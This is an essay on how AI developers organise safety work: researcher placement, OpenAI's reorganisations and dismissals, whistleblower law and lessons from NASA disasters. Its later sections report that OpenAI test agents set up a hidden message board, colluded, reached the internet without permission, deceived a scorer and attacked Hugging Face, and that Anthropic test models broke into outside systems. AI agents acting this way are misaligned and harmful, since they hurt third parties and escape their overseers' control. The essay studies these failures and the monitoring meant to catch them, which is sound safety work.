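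Two other tests of agents had different results. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak relationship between models' general ability and their inclination to use dangerous capabilities. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable models generally behaved more safely when using a computer for long tasks, though it left out attempts that failed before anyone could judge them safe or unsafe. An agent that understands instructions better will make fewer mistakes, but it may be no less willing to do harm. Developers already have a commercial reason to reduce these mistakes, so additional safety researchers would probably contribute more by working on agents' willingness to do harm.

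### A break-even calculation

Suppose that a fraction m of safety researchers moves into the developers and becomes k times as productive there, while everyone else works as before. The amount of safety work done each year is then 1 − m + mk times what it was, which is the same as 1 + m(k − 1). Suppose also that the move causes extra spillover, which shortens the time available before AI becomes dangerous by a fraction d. Total safety work rises only if

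(1 + m(k − 1))(1 − d) > 1.

Suppose a tenth of researchers move and become 50 per cent more productive, so that m = 0.1 and k = 1.5. The amount of work done each year rises by 5 per cent. The move then increases the total work done before dangerous AI arrives only if d is below 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8 per cent. If dangerous AI were otherwise five years away, bringing it 87 days closer would cancel the gain.

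If a tenth of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers estimated in 2025 moved to AGI developers, each of those 60 could speed up AI by about a day and a half before the move stopped being worthwhile. Christiano guessed that he had sped up AI by a few days, but he also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done the most to speed it up. A typical safety researcher presumably does much less, so by his figures the move could easily be worthwhile. But if his critic is right about RLHF, a single commercially valuable method might speed up AI by as much as the limit for all 60 combined.

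The answer is also sensitive to k, which nobody has measured. If the researchers became three times as productive, d could be as high as 16.7 per cent, but if they became only 10 per cent more productive, it would have to stay below 1 per cent. Only extra spillover counts towards d, so a researcher who would have published the same commercially useful method from a university adds nothing to it by joining a developer.

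The same formula can include adoption. If developers are twice as likely to use an insider's results, and only the results they use count, then an insider who is 1.5 times as productive does three times as much useful work. The limit on d then rises from 4.8 to 16.7 per cent. This could make adoption more important than speed, but the history of emergent misalignment suggests that the advantage may be small for methods that need few resources and are easy to explain.

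The formula's biggest mistake is probably that it treats every month as equally valuable. Some safety work is possible only on later models. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano said the strongest argument against the impact of his early work was that most of the follow-up research had not worked very well on GPT-3. He also expects most effective safety work to happen when models are much closer to being dangerous.

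Suppose that half of all useful safety work in a five-year period can happen only in the final year, on the most advanced models, and that the rest is spread evenly over the first four. If spillover removes three months from the first four years, about 3 per cent of the total is lost, which is less than the 5 per cent gained by moving researchers inside. If it removes three months from the final year, the loss is 12.5 per cent, and the move does more harm than good. Developing advanced models sooner is therefore much less harmful if developers then spend as long studying them as they otherwise would have.

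Slowing down early could backfire. Christiano argued that if people avoid making models useful now, they may underestimate what the models can do, then rush to invest when they find out. In that case d would partly reverse, because some of the time lost early would come back later. The opposite could also happen if early profits pay for bigger training runs throughout.

The formula also leaves out differences in the value of research. Ten more papers on a familiar problem may be worth less than one discovery that nobody at a developer was looking for, such as emergent misalignment. The formula omits the loss of independent critics when outsiders join a company, and the possibility that automated researchers will soon run most experiments. If they do, the number of people who move will matter less than how much computing power developers give to safety and whether outsiders can use models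 as good as the developers' own.

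## What happens to safety staff inside a company

A safety researcher gains little by joining a developer if other teams get the computing power or her managers can ignore her. Integration could give her more authority, because she would help make decisions from the start instead of commenting on them at the end. But it could leave her with less if it breaks up the team that would have supported her and puts her under a manager whose job is to finish a model. OpenAI's record is the best evidence of which happens, because the company has reorganised its safety staff so often since 2023.

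### OpenAI's reorganisations

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had helped invent RLHF. OpenAI gave them four years to solve the main technical problems and promised them 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

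The team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised, according to a Fortune report cited in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Even if it had, its share would have shrunk as the company grew. If OpenAI's total computing power had tripled every year, a fixed amount equal to 20 per cent of the total in 2023 would have been 6.7 per cent a year later and 2.2 per cent after two years.

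Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike said that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported. The same week, OpenAI closed his team and said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts".

Leike's complaint alone doesn't prove neglect, because most team leaders want more computing power than their company will spare. But his team lasted only ten months, even though it had been promised a specific amount of computing power and had a co-founder in charge, which should have protected it. Few of the team's members were left to integrate. OpenAI had credited ten people, apart from administrative and communications staff, on the team's December 2023 announcement of research grants. By Transformer's count, only three of them still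 worked at the company.

Later that month OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2024) reported that its members included Altman, so the chief executive was helping to oversee himself. He left the committee in September, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024), and Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, became its chair.

While the board's oversight became more independent, the safety teams kept losing their leaders. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, to research on reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had once been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, resigned in October, partly because of limits on what he could publish. OpenAI then split up his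 team as well.

By April 2025 Mądry's successor had also given up the post, and OpenAI had spread preparedness work across several teams. It made the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, responsible for judging whether safeguards were adequate. The group's leaders serve for one year, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. A chair who objects to a launch may also be gone before the executives she argued with. Another former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company they could "never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it. Spreading safety work across teams is unlikely to help if staff don't know which parts are theirs.

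In 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described this pattern beyond OpenAI, with examples from Meta and Google. Executives support an idealistic team for a while, then lose interest and cut its funding. When its members complain in public, the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation and says its work is now everyone's responsibility.

OpenAI tried to rebuild, hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead preparedness, although it closed another team, Mission Alignment, early the same year. In July Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Chen argued that integration would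 give safety an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it, but the two sides describe much the same arrangement, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Senior staff in existing teams are each responsible for one subject, such as biological or cyber risk, and OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro now works on the implications of self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

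Having somebody combine the specialists' findings matters more than whether the team still exists. The Hugging Face attack involved both hacking and hundreds of agents cooperating without permission, and a cyber specialist might notice only the hacking. Jain could combine the findings if she has the time and enough standing with Glaese.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September gives some support to Mark Chen's argument, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the new reporting line made a difference. The earlier reorganisations look worse for integration, because in each one a team lost its leader or stopped being a separate team, and OpenAI has not shown that the people who remained gained any power in return.

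### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks and has led alignment research there. Anthropic's safety framework of October 2024 made the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving decisions to train and release models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer that month. He has the authority to stop a release, but he also helps run the research he might have to hold back. Staff can report suspected breaches of the framework anonymously, and the officer must tell the board about serious ones. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board.

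In 2024, Google DeepMind's researchers on long-term dangers worked in the same part of the company as the staff who train its Gemini models to be safe. Anca Dragan led both groups, and co-founder Shane Legg sponsored the long-term work. The long-term team said it had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by a further 37 per cent by August 2024, while OpenAI was losing its equivalent staff. Legg also leads the AGI Safety Council, but Google has not published a rule that lets the council, or any safety employee, stop a launch. In April 2025, Obsolete noted that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Google may well have tested the model thoroughly, but it evidently did not delay the release over the missing report.

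Neither company appears to have promised its safety researchers a share of its computing power, as OpenAI did in 2023, so outsiders can compare the two companies' safety resources only by counting safety staff.

The clearest written power to block a release is at OpenAI. An October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general lets the Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Directors hold this power, however, and a researcher benefits from it only if her concern reaches them and she still has a job afterwards.

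### The dismissals of October 2026

In 2025 Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, and Jasmine Wang co-authored it. By summer 2026 all three worked on safety at OpenAI. Staff at some developers were by then discussing models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed.

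Balesni proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and says he first removed company secrets and got permission to speak to Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In that role, he exchanged messages with Greenblatt, who was helping METR. They used OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Wang had signed a letter calling for slower AI development.

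On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

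All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had done wrong. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account in the Financial Express, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

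OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use was not the only reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the email account was not itself the problem. The company later cited a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

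OpenAI's position is more reasonable than its short statements suggest. The designs of its models are among its most valuable secrets, and Anthropic withholds its own designs even from METR. An employer cannot check what an employee sent in disappearing messages. OpenAI may also have legal reasons not to publish evidence about former staff, who have an interest in their own privacy. OpenAI had also tolerated public criticism. thezvi quotes a recent post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

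The dispute is over whether the three mishandled secrets and whether that was the real reason OpenAI fired them. Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired them after an investigation, that Korbak had used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, or that Wang had opened an executive's email. OpenAI also says it strongly agrees with the recommendations in the letter the three published afterwards, which asked it to admit outside assessors, keep models monitorable and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field.

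No court or independent investigator appears to have settled why the three people lost their jobs. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and blamed the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major developer had faced the same problem. The lawsuit is poor evidence about why the three lost their jobs, because it centres on the attack and, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes, no court has tested its allegations.

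The dismissals may discourage the remaining staff, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but staff who don't know which rule the three broke would have reason to be cautious. The letter from the three also asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help whichever side is right, because honest staff would know what they may do and OpenAI could more easily prove a violation.

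Balesni and Korbak were unusually influential for employees who mainly did research. One could take a proposal to a board member, and the other had a central role in the year's most important safety investigation. But neither could make OpenAI justify his dismissal.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

American law often protects employees who report that their employer is breaking the law. These protections do little for someone who thinks a legal training run could cause a catastrophe. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained publicly about this gap and about confidentiality agreements that kept them quiet. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali,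 Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story.

They also describe a case that shows how hard retaliation is to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the firing. She denies the discrimination.

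California has partly closed the gap. A law in force since January 2026 protects certain employees of frontier developers who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report the danger to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

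Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the law narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. The law's main protection covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. This creates a problem for integration, because an engineer who shares safety duties with everyone else may have to argue that they were part of her job, while a member of a dedicated safety team can easily show that she qualifies.

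The law also does not clearly protect the conversations at issue in October. Balesni's discussion with a board member might count as a protected report if he believed the danger was serious and specific enough. His exchanges with Greenblatt probably would not, because Greenblatt was neither a public official nor an OpenAI manager.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect contractors, current staff and former employees who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

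### The Columbia accident

A safety office can fail to stop a project even if nobody threatens its staff. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and struck the left wing. NASA engineers tried three times to get photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. On 1 February, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

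In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that safety staff had attended meetings about the foam strike but were passive and did not pass on the engineers' worries. The board attributed this partly to funding. NASA's safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its resources and could not carry out detailed analyses of its own. The programme's concerns about cost and schedule could therefore influence safety decisions without anyone intending it.

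NASA had a chance to fix this after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, when a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created an office at its headquarters, but the safety staff at its space centres still depended on the programmes they checked. During Columbia's flight, managers also expected the worried engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, which the engineers could not do without the photographs. The managers should have demanded proof that the shuttle was safe.

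The board recommended a separate technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to grant exceptions to them. It would decide which events counted as abnormal and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over all shuttle safety staff.

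OpenAI's structure since July 2026 resembles the one the board criticised, because the safety teams report to an executive who is also responsible for research. The board asked NASA to separate its engineering from the power to set requirements and grant exceptions, but not from all safety work. A defender of OpenAI's structure could argue that AI safety researchers have to change how a model learns and can't do so from a separate department, whereas shuttle safety staff mostly checked other people's engineering. A developer could still follow the board's approach by letting safety researchers design safer training alongside everyone else, while a separately funded group decides whether the result is safe enough.

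### Tests of authority

A company's organisation chart may not show whether it has integrated its safety work or merely dissolved its safety team. Four questions help to tell the difference.

The first question is whether safety staff have a budget that the teams they check cannot take away. At an AI developer, that budget is mostly computing power. A company that promises computing power to safety staff should promise a share of its current total, not of what it owned in an earlier year, and someone outside the research organisation should confirm that the staff received it. If OpenAI had published the share received every three months, the dispute over the 20 per cent promised to its Superalignment team would probably not have lasted.

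Safety staff also need a right to take a concern past their own manager to someone who gains nothing from the launch. At OpenAI that could be Kolter's committee. This right is more useful if the committee has to answer in writing before the company acts, because a warning that arrives after the launch is too late to affect it. Balesni's access to a board member seems to have depended on his own contacts and persistence, which a new employee would not have.

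Safety staff have a veto only if a launch stops when they and the research leaders disagree and neither side gives way. Otherwise, they only give advice. An absolute veto could let one overcautious person block a useful model, and it would tempt managers to appoint somebody who never objects. A reasonable compromise is to let the chief executive overrule an objection, but only by giving the board written reasons. Outsiders could then tell from the number of delays and overruled objections whether the safety staff have real power.

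Giving safety staff authority is worth little if the company can easily dismiss those who use it. European data protection law requires companies to give their data protection officers adequate resources and direct access to top management, and forbids companies to dismiss or penalise them for doing their job. International banking standards go further in one respect. The board must approve the removal of a chief risk officer, and the bank should announce the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its regulator.

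Similar rules would still have let OpenAI fire someone who leaked its secrets, but the company would first have had to show the evidence to people who had not run the investigation. They could have checked it without publishing anything confidential.

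## Whether a safety culture helps a group notice danger

Safety staff can use their authority only after somebody has noticed a problem, and noticing takes several steps. Suppose an agent under test contacts a computer it should not be able to reach. Some system has to record the connection. Then a person has to see the record, recognise it as abnormal and report it, and the report has to reach someone who can act.

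Long chains like this fail easily. If each of the five steps works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the warning gets through only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). A second team with an independent chain would raise that to about 83 per cent (1 − 0.41²), but two teams in one company share tools and habits, so they would often miss the same things.

Advocates of a safety culture hope it will make each step more reliable. Integration could help too, because safety staff would work where the signals first appear, though people who see strange behaviour every day may stop finding it strange.

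### Where warnings get lost

Sometimes a group gets no signal of danger, because a filter that is switched off raises no alerts, just like a working filter with nothing to catch. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' chats, about 133 million of them, for eleven months, until April 2026.

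Even if a system records the signal, a person may never read it. A developer's tests produce far more text than its staff can read, so they read samples or use another model to read it.

People mostly look for dangers they already have in mind, so someone may read the right record and still not see what it means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The grades cover only written commitments, and the companies' staff may do more.

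People also explain warnings away. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank. When a test showed that higher interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, its risk department responded by changing assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank.

Reporting also has drawbacks, because most warnings turn out to be false alarms. A manager who shows irritation at these will soon hear few true warnings. Kroll and colleagues mention a senior Meta executive who named her conference room "Only Good News". A report can also go to someone who has no power to act or who has only part of the relevant information.

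Even a good safety culture can't recover information that nobody logged, although a group that worries about failure is more likely to log it. One way to tell a cultural failure from a gap in monitoring is to ask whether anybody had the information. If somebody did, but the group's habits kept people from taking it seriously or passing it on, the failure was at least partly cultural.

### High-reliability organisations

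In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants that had fewer serious accidents than expected for such dangerous work. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised the habits of these high-reliability organisations in five principles.

Three habits help a group notice danger. "Preoccupation with failure" means treating a near miss as a sign that the system is weak, even though it is more comfortable to conclude that the system worked. "Reluctance to simplify" means distrusting the first convenient label. Managers failed to do this during Columbia's last flight, when they treated the foam strike as a familiar maintenance problem. "Sensitivity to operations" means that leaders keep track of what is happening on the front line instead of relying on summaries.

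"Commitment to resilience" means training people and keeping spare resources to contain the failures that happen despite precautions. "Deference to expertise" means that in an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. This also shortens the path from the person who sees a danger to the person who can act on it.

In one of the best-known stories from this research, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent the ship's airborne planes to bases on land until the tool was found. The next day, his superiors commended him at a ceremony on deck. The equivalent at an AI developer would be an engineer admitting that she may have left a test environment connected to the internet, and her manager halting the tests and thanking her in front of everyone.

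Kroll and colleagues describe similar habits in organisations with strong safety records. Staff investigate small irregularities before they cause harm. They share responsibility for safety widely, but everyone knows who makes the decisions. According to one former employee, it was unclear who made decisions at OpenAI in 2025.

The Berkeley group weakened its research by choosing organisations for their good records. To show that the habits caused the records, researchers would also have to look for organisations that had the same habits and suffered disasters anyway. Carrier crews know what normal looks like because they repeat the same operations thousands of times with familiar equipment, an advantage that developers' staff often lack when they test a new model.

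After studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complicated, and a fault in one part affects the others so quickly, that occasional accidents are unavoidable however careful the staff are. If frontier AI is such a system, a good safety culture would still prevent many accidents, but that would not be enough if one of the remaining accidents could be catastrophic.

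### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape.

Engineers had known about damage to these O-rings since the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, although the design was supposed to allow none. That shuttle came home safely, so engineers and managers analysed the damage, calculated that the joint still had a margin of safety, and went on flying. When similar damage appeared later, they regarded it as within their experience. In her 1996 book on the disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for this process, in which a group departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

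Vaughan's account is unsettling because so few of the people in it acted badly. People at NASA held the reviews that the rules required and wrote down their reasons, and each decision looked sensible compared with the previous one.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA's managers challenged them, and the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe. Thiokol's own managers then withdrew the recommendation. Experts had recognised the signal and reported it to people who could have stopped the launch. Kroll and colleagues conclude that dissenters need protection and real influence over the decision, as well as permission to dissent.

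The engineers' case was also weaker than it could have been. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster added the flights without damage, which revealed a link with cold. The rings had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 19°C or above and on all four flights at 17°C or below, and Challenger launched at about 2°C. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is about 1 in 300.

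The engineers who objected to the Challenger launch would have made a stronger case with a better chart. NASA and Thiokol already had all the numbers for it, but nobody had put them together in time.

### Surveys of safety culture and climate

Disasters are poor evidence about culture in general, because investigators who know that a rocket exploded will look for bad habits and usually find some. With surveys, researchers can at least ask the same questions at organisations that had no disaster.

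In 2014 Stephanie Morrow and colleagues published a study of safety culture at 63 American nuclear power sites, almost the whole industry. They compared survey answers from 2,876 workers with records of each site's performance, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. Sites whose workers rated the culture more highly tended to do better on several measures at the time. The ratings were related to fewer measures of the sites' performance a year later.

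With 63 sites, a correlation must be at least about 0.25 in size to be statistically significant, and a correlation of 0.25 would account for only about 6 per cent of the variation between sites. The study also could not test whether culture prevents the accidents people fear most, because American plants have had hardly any.

Ordinary workplace injuries have been studied much more. This research usually measures "safety climate", meaning workers' shared impression of how much their managers care about safety. In 2009, Michael Christian and colleagues combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about −0.39 between a work group's climate and its accidents and injuries, meaning that groups with better climates tended to have fewer. The correlation was only about −0.14 when they used individual workers' own impressions. An earlier review by Sharon Clarke found a weak relationship overall,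 and a more dependable one in studies that measured climate first and counted accidents afterwards.

Whether culture is measured before or after injuries matters because people may judge a culture by its results. A crew that has gone two years without an injury, for example, may conclude that management cares about safety. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues compared the two directions. They found that safety climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of about −0.24, but past injuries predicted climate slightly better, at about −0.29.

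The objection that people infer culture from outcomes is partly right, but it doesn't explain the whole relationship, because climate ratings also predicted later injuries. But a dangerous site could produce both low ratings and later injuries even if its managers' attitudes made no difference.

Experiments deal with that problem better. In a 2002 study, Dov Zohar gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety. The supervisors began to do so more often, minor injuries fell, and more workers wore earplugs. Supervisors in the comparison groups talked about safety as often as before. This is encouraging evidence that managers can change a culture by changing what supervisors pay attention to every day.

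It is less clear that the lesson carries over to AI. Minor injuries are frequent and familiar, so workers quickly learn whether a new habit helps. The dangers people fear from frontier models are rare and may be new. An organisation can be good at preventing minor injuries but bad at noticing rare dangers. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was safe.

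Kroll and colleagues also warn against treating culture as a tool that a company can install. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey, who complained that engineers talk about culture as if it were an operating system. For example, a developer could appoint an official critic and find that nothing changes. In experiments on group decisions, a person assigned to play devil's advocate has little effect if the others see the role as a formality.

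This warning shouldn't discourage developers from trying. Kroll and colleagues accept that team training can substantially improve safety when it helps junior staff challenge senior ones, and the supervisors in Zohar's study changed their behaviour after simple feedback. Kroll and colleagues also base their argument largely on famous disasters, so it suffers from the same hindsight as other accident histories. The warning applies best to a company that announces a safety culture but leaves its schedules, promotions and decision-making unchanged.

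### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. They had turned an internal software service into a message board. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine part of the evidence. The two organizations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on the board and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

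OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this weeks earlier. The company's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious activity on the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test did not have to stop |
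| 4–5 July | The software service crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents started a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its own data |
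| 19–20 July | Another security alert led staff to ExploitGym and to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Staff stopped the tests, contacted Hugging Face and realised that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |

Hugging Face was therefore the first to disclose the attack. OpenAI learned of its own role on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and announced it the next day. The connection became clear when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI's staff had found.

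The failure to detect the attack between 8 and 13 July was mainly due to a gap in monitoring. OpenAI had used chain-of-thought monitoring mostly on models its staff used for coding, and much less on research tests. In their reasoning, the agents wrote openly and in plain English about trying to deceive the test's scorer, but nobody read it in time.

The failures in May and June were more cultural, because people had the information. A team had seen the message board in late May, and the on-call staff identified it again on 27 June. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not realize that the board existed or that the agents' messages were significant. Those leaders had the service rebuilt to fix a security weakness. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but agents had a new one running within days.

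The responders treated the problem as a software fault. The software was faulty, and they repaired it quickly, but the agents' persistent efforts to get around the rules did not depend on that fault. "Reluctance to simplify" should prevent this kind of mistake, which would have been easier to avoid if the team that saw the board in May had taken part in the response.

Vaughan's idea may also explain the decision on 27 June. Reward hacking, in which a model earns its score by an unintended route, is so common that OpenAI calls it a long-standing problem of the whole field. The people who built ExploitGym had also suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. Staff used to agents cheating on hard tasks could easily have taken the alert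 for another case of cheating.

That explanation is plausible but unproven, since OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons. The staff may simply have had no rule about when a message board between agents counts as an emergency. OpenAI is now writing such rules, which suggests that the old ones were unclear.

Hindsight also makes the staff look worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the signals that mattered, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. But on-call staff also deal with alerts that turn out to be harmless, and without knowing how many similar ones there were that summer, outsiders can't judge how bad the decision looked at the time.

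OpenAI says that its new chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is believable, given how openly the agents wrote. However, OpenAI already understood the incident when it made this claim, and a new kind of misbehaviour may be harder to catch.

An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. The June alert reached people two weeks before the break-in, but the tests continued. Perhaps the more important change, then, is that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive. This reverses the burden of proof placed on the shuttle engineers, who had to prove that there was danger.

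### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic started looking for similar problems two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It took only a day to identify three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest dating from April.

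An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open, and neither company knew. The two victims Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything either.

Anthropic deserves credit for treating a rival's failure as a warning about itself, as preoccupation with failure requires. The episode is also a good argument for prompt disclosure, because Anthropic might have taken much longer to look if OpenAI had kept quiet.

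Anthropic's failure was mostly a gap in monitoring. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. For most tests, automated systems reviewed only a sample of the transcripts, and only afterwards.

Indifference doesn't explain this well, since a group can worry a great deal about danger and still look for it in the wrong place. In the spring Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work because it believed its exposure was growing faster than its defences. All of that work went into the company's own systems and mostly left out tests, especially those run by partners.

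The July review also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, because the AI agent it relied on to search for the relevant transcripts overlooked one set. METR's independent investigation helped Anthropic notice the incident in August, since the company discovered the oversight while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first pass to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious.

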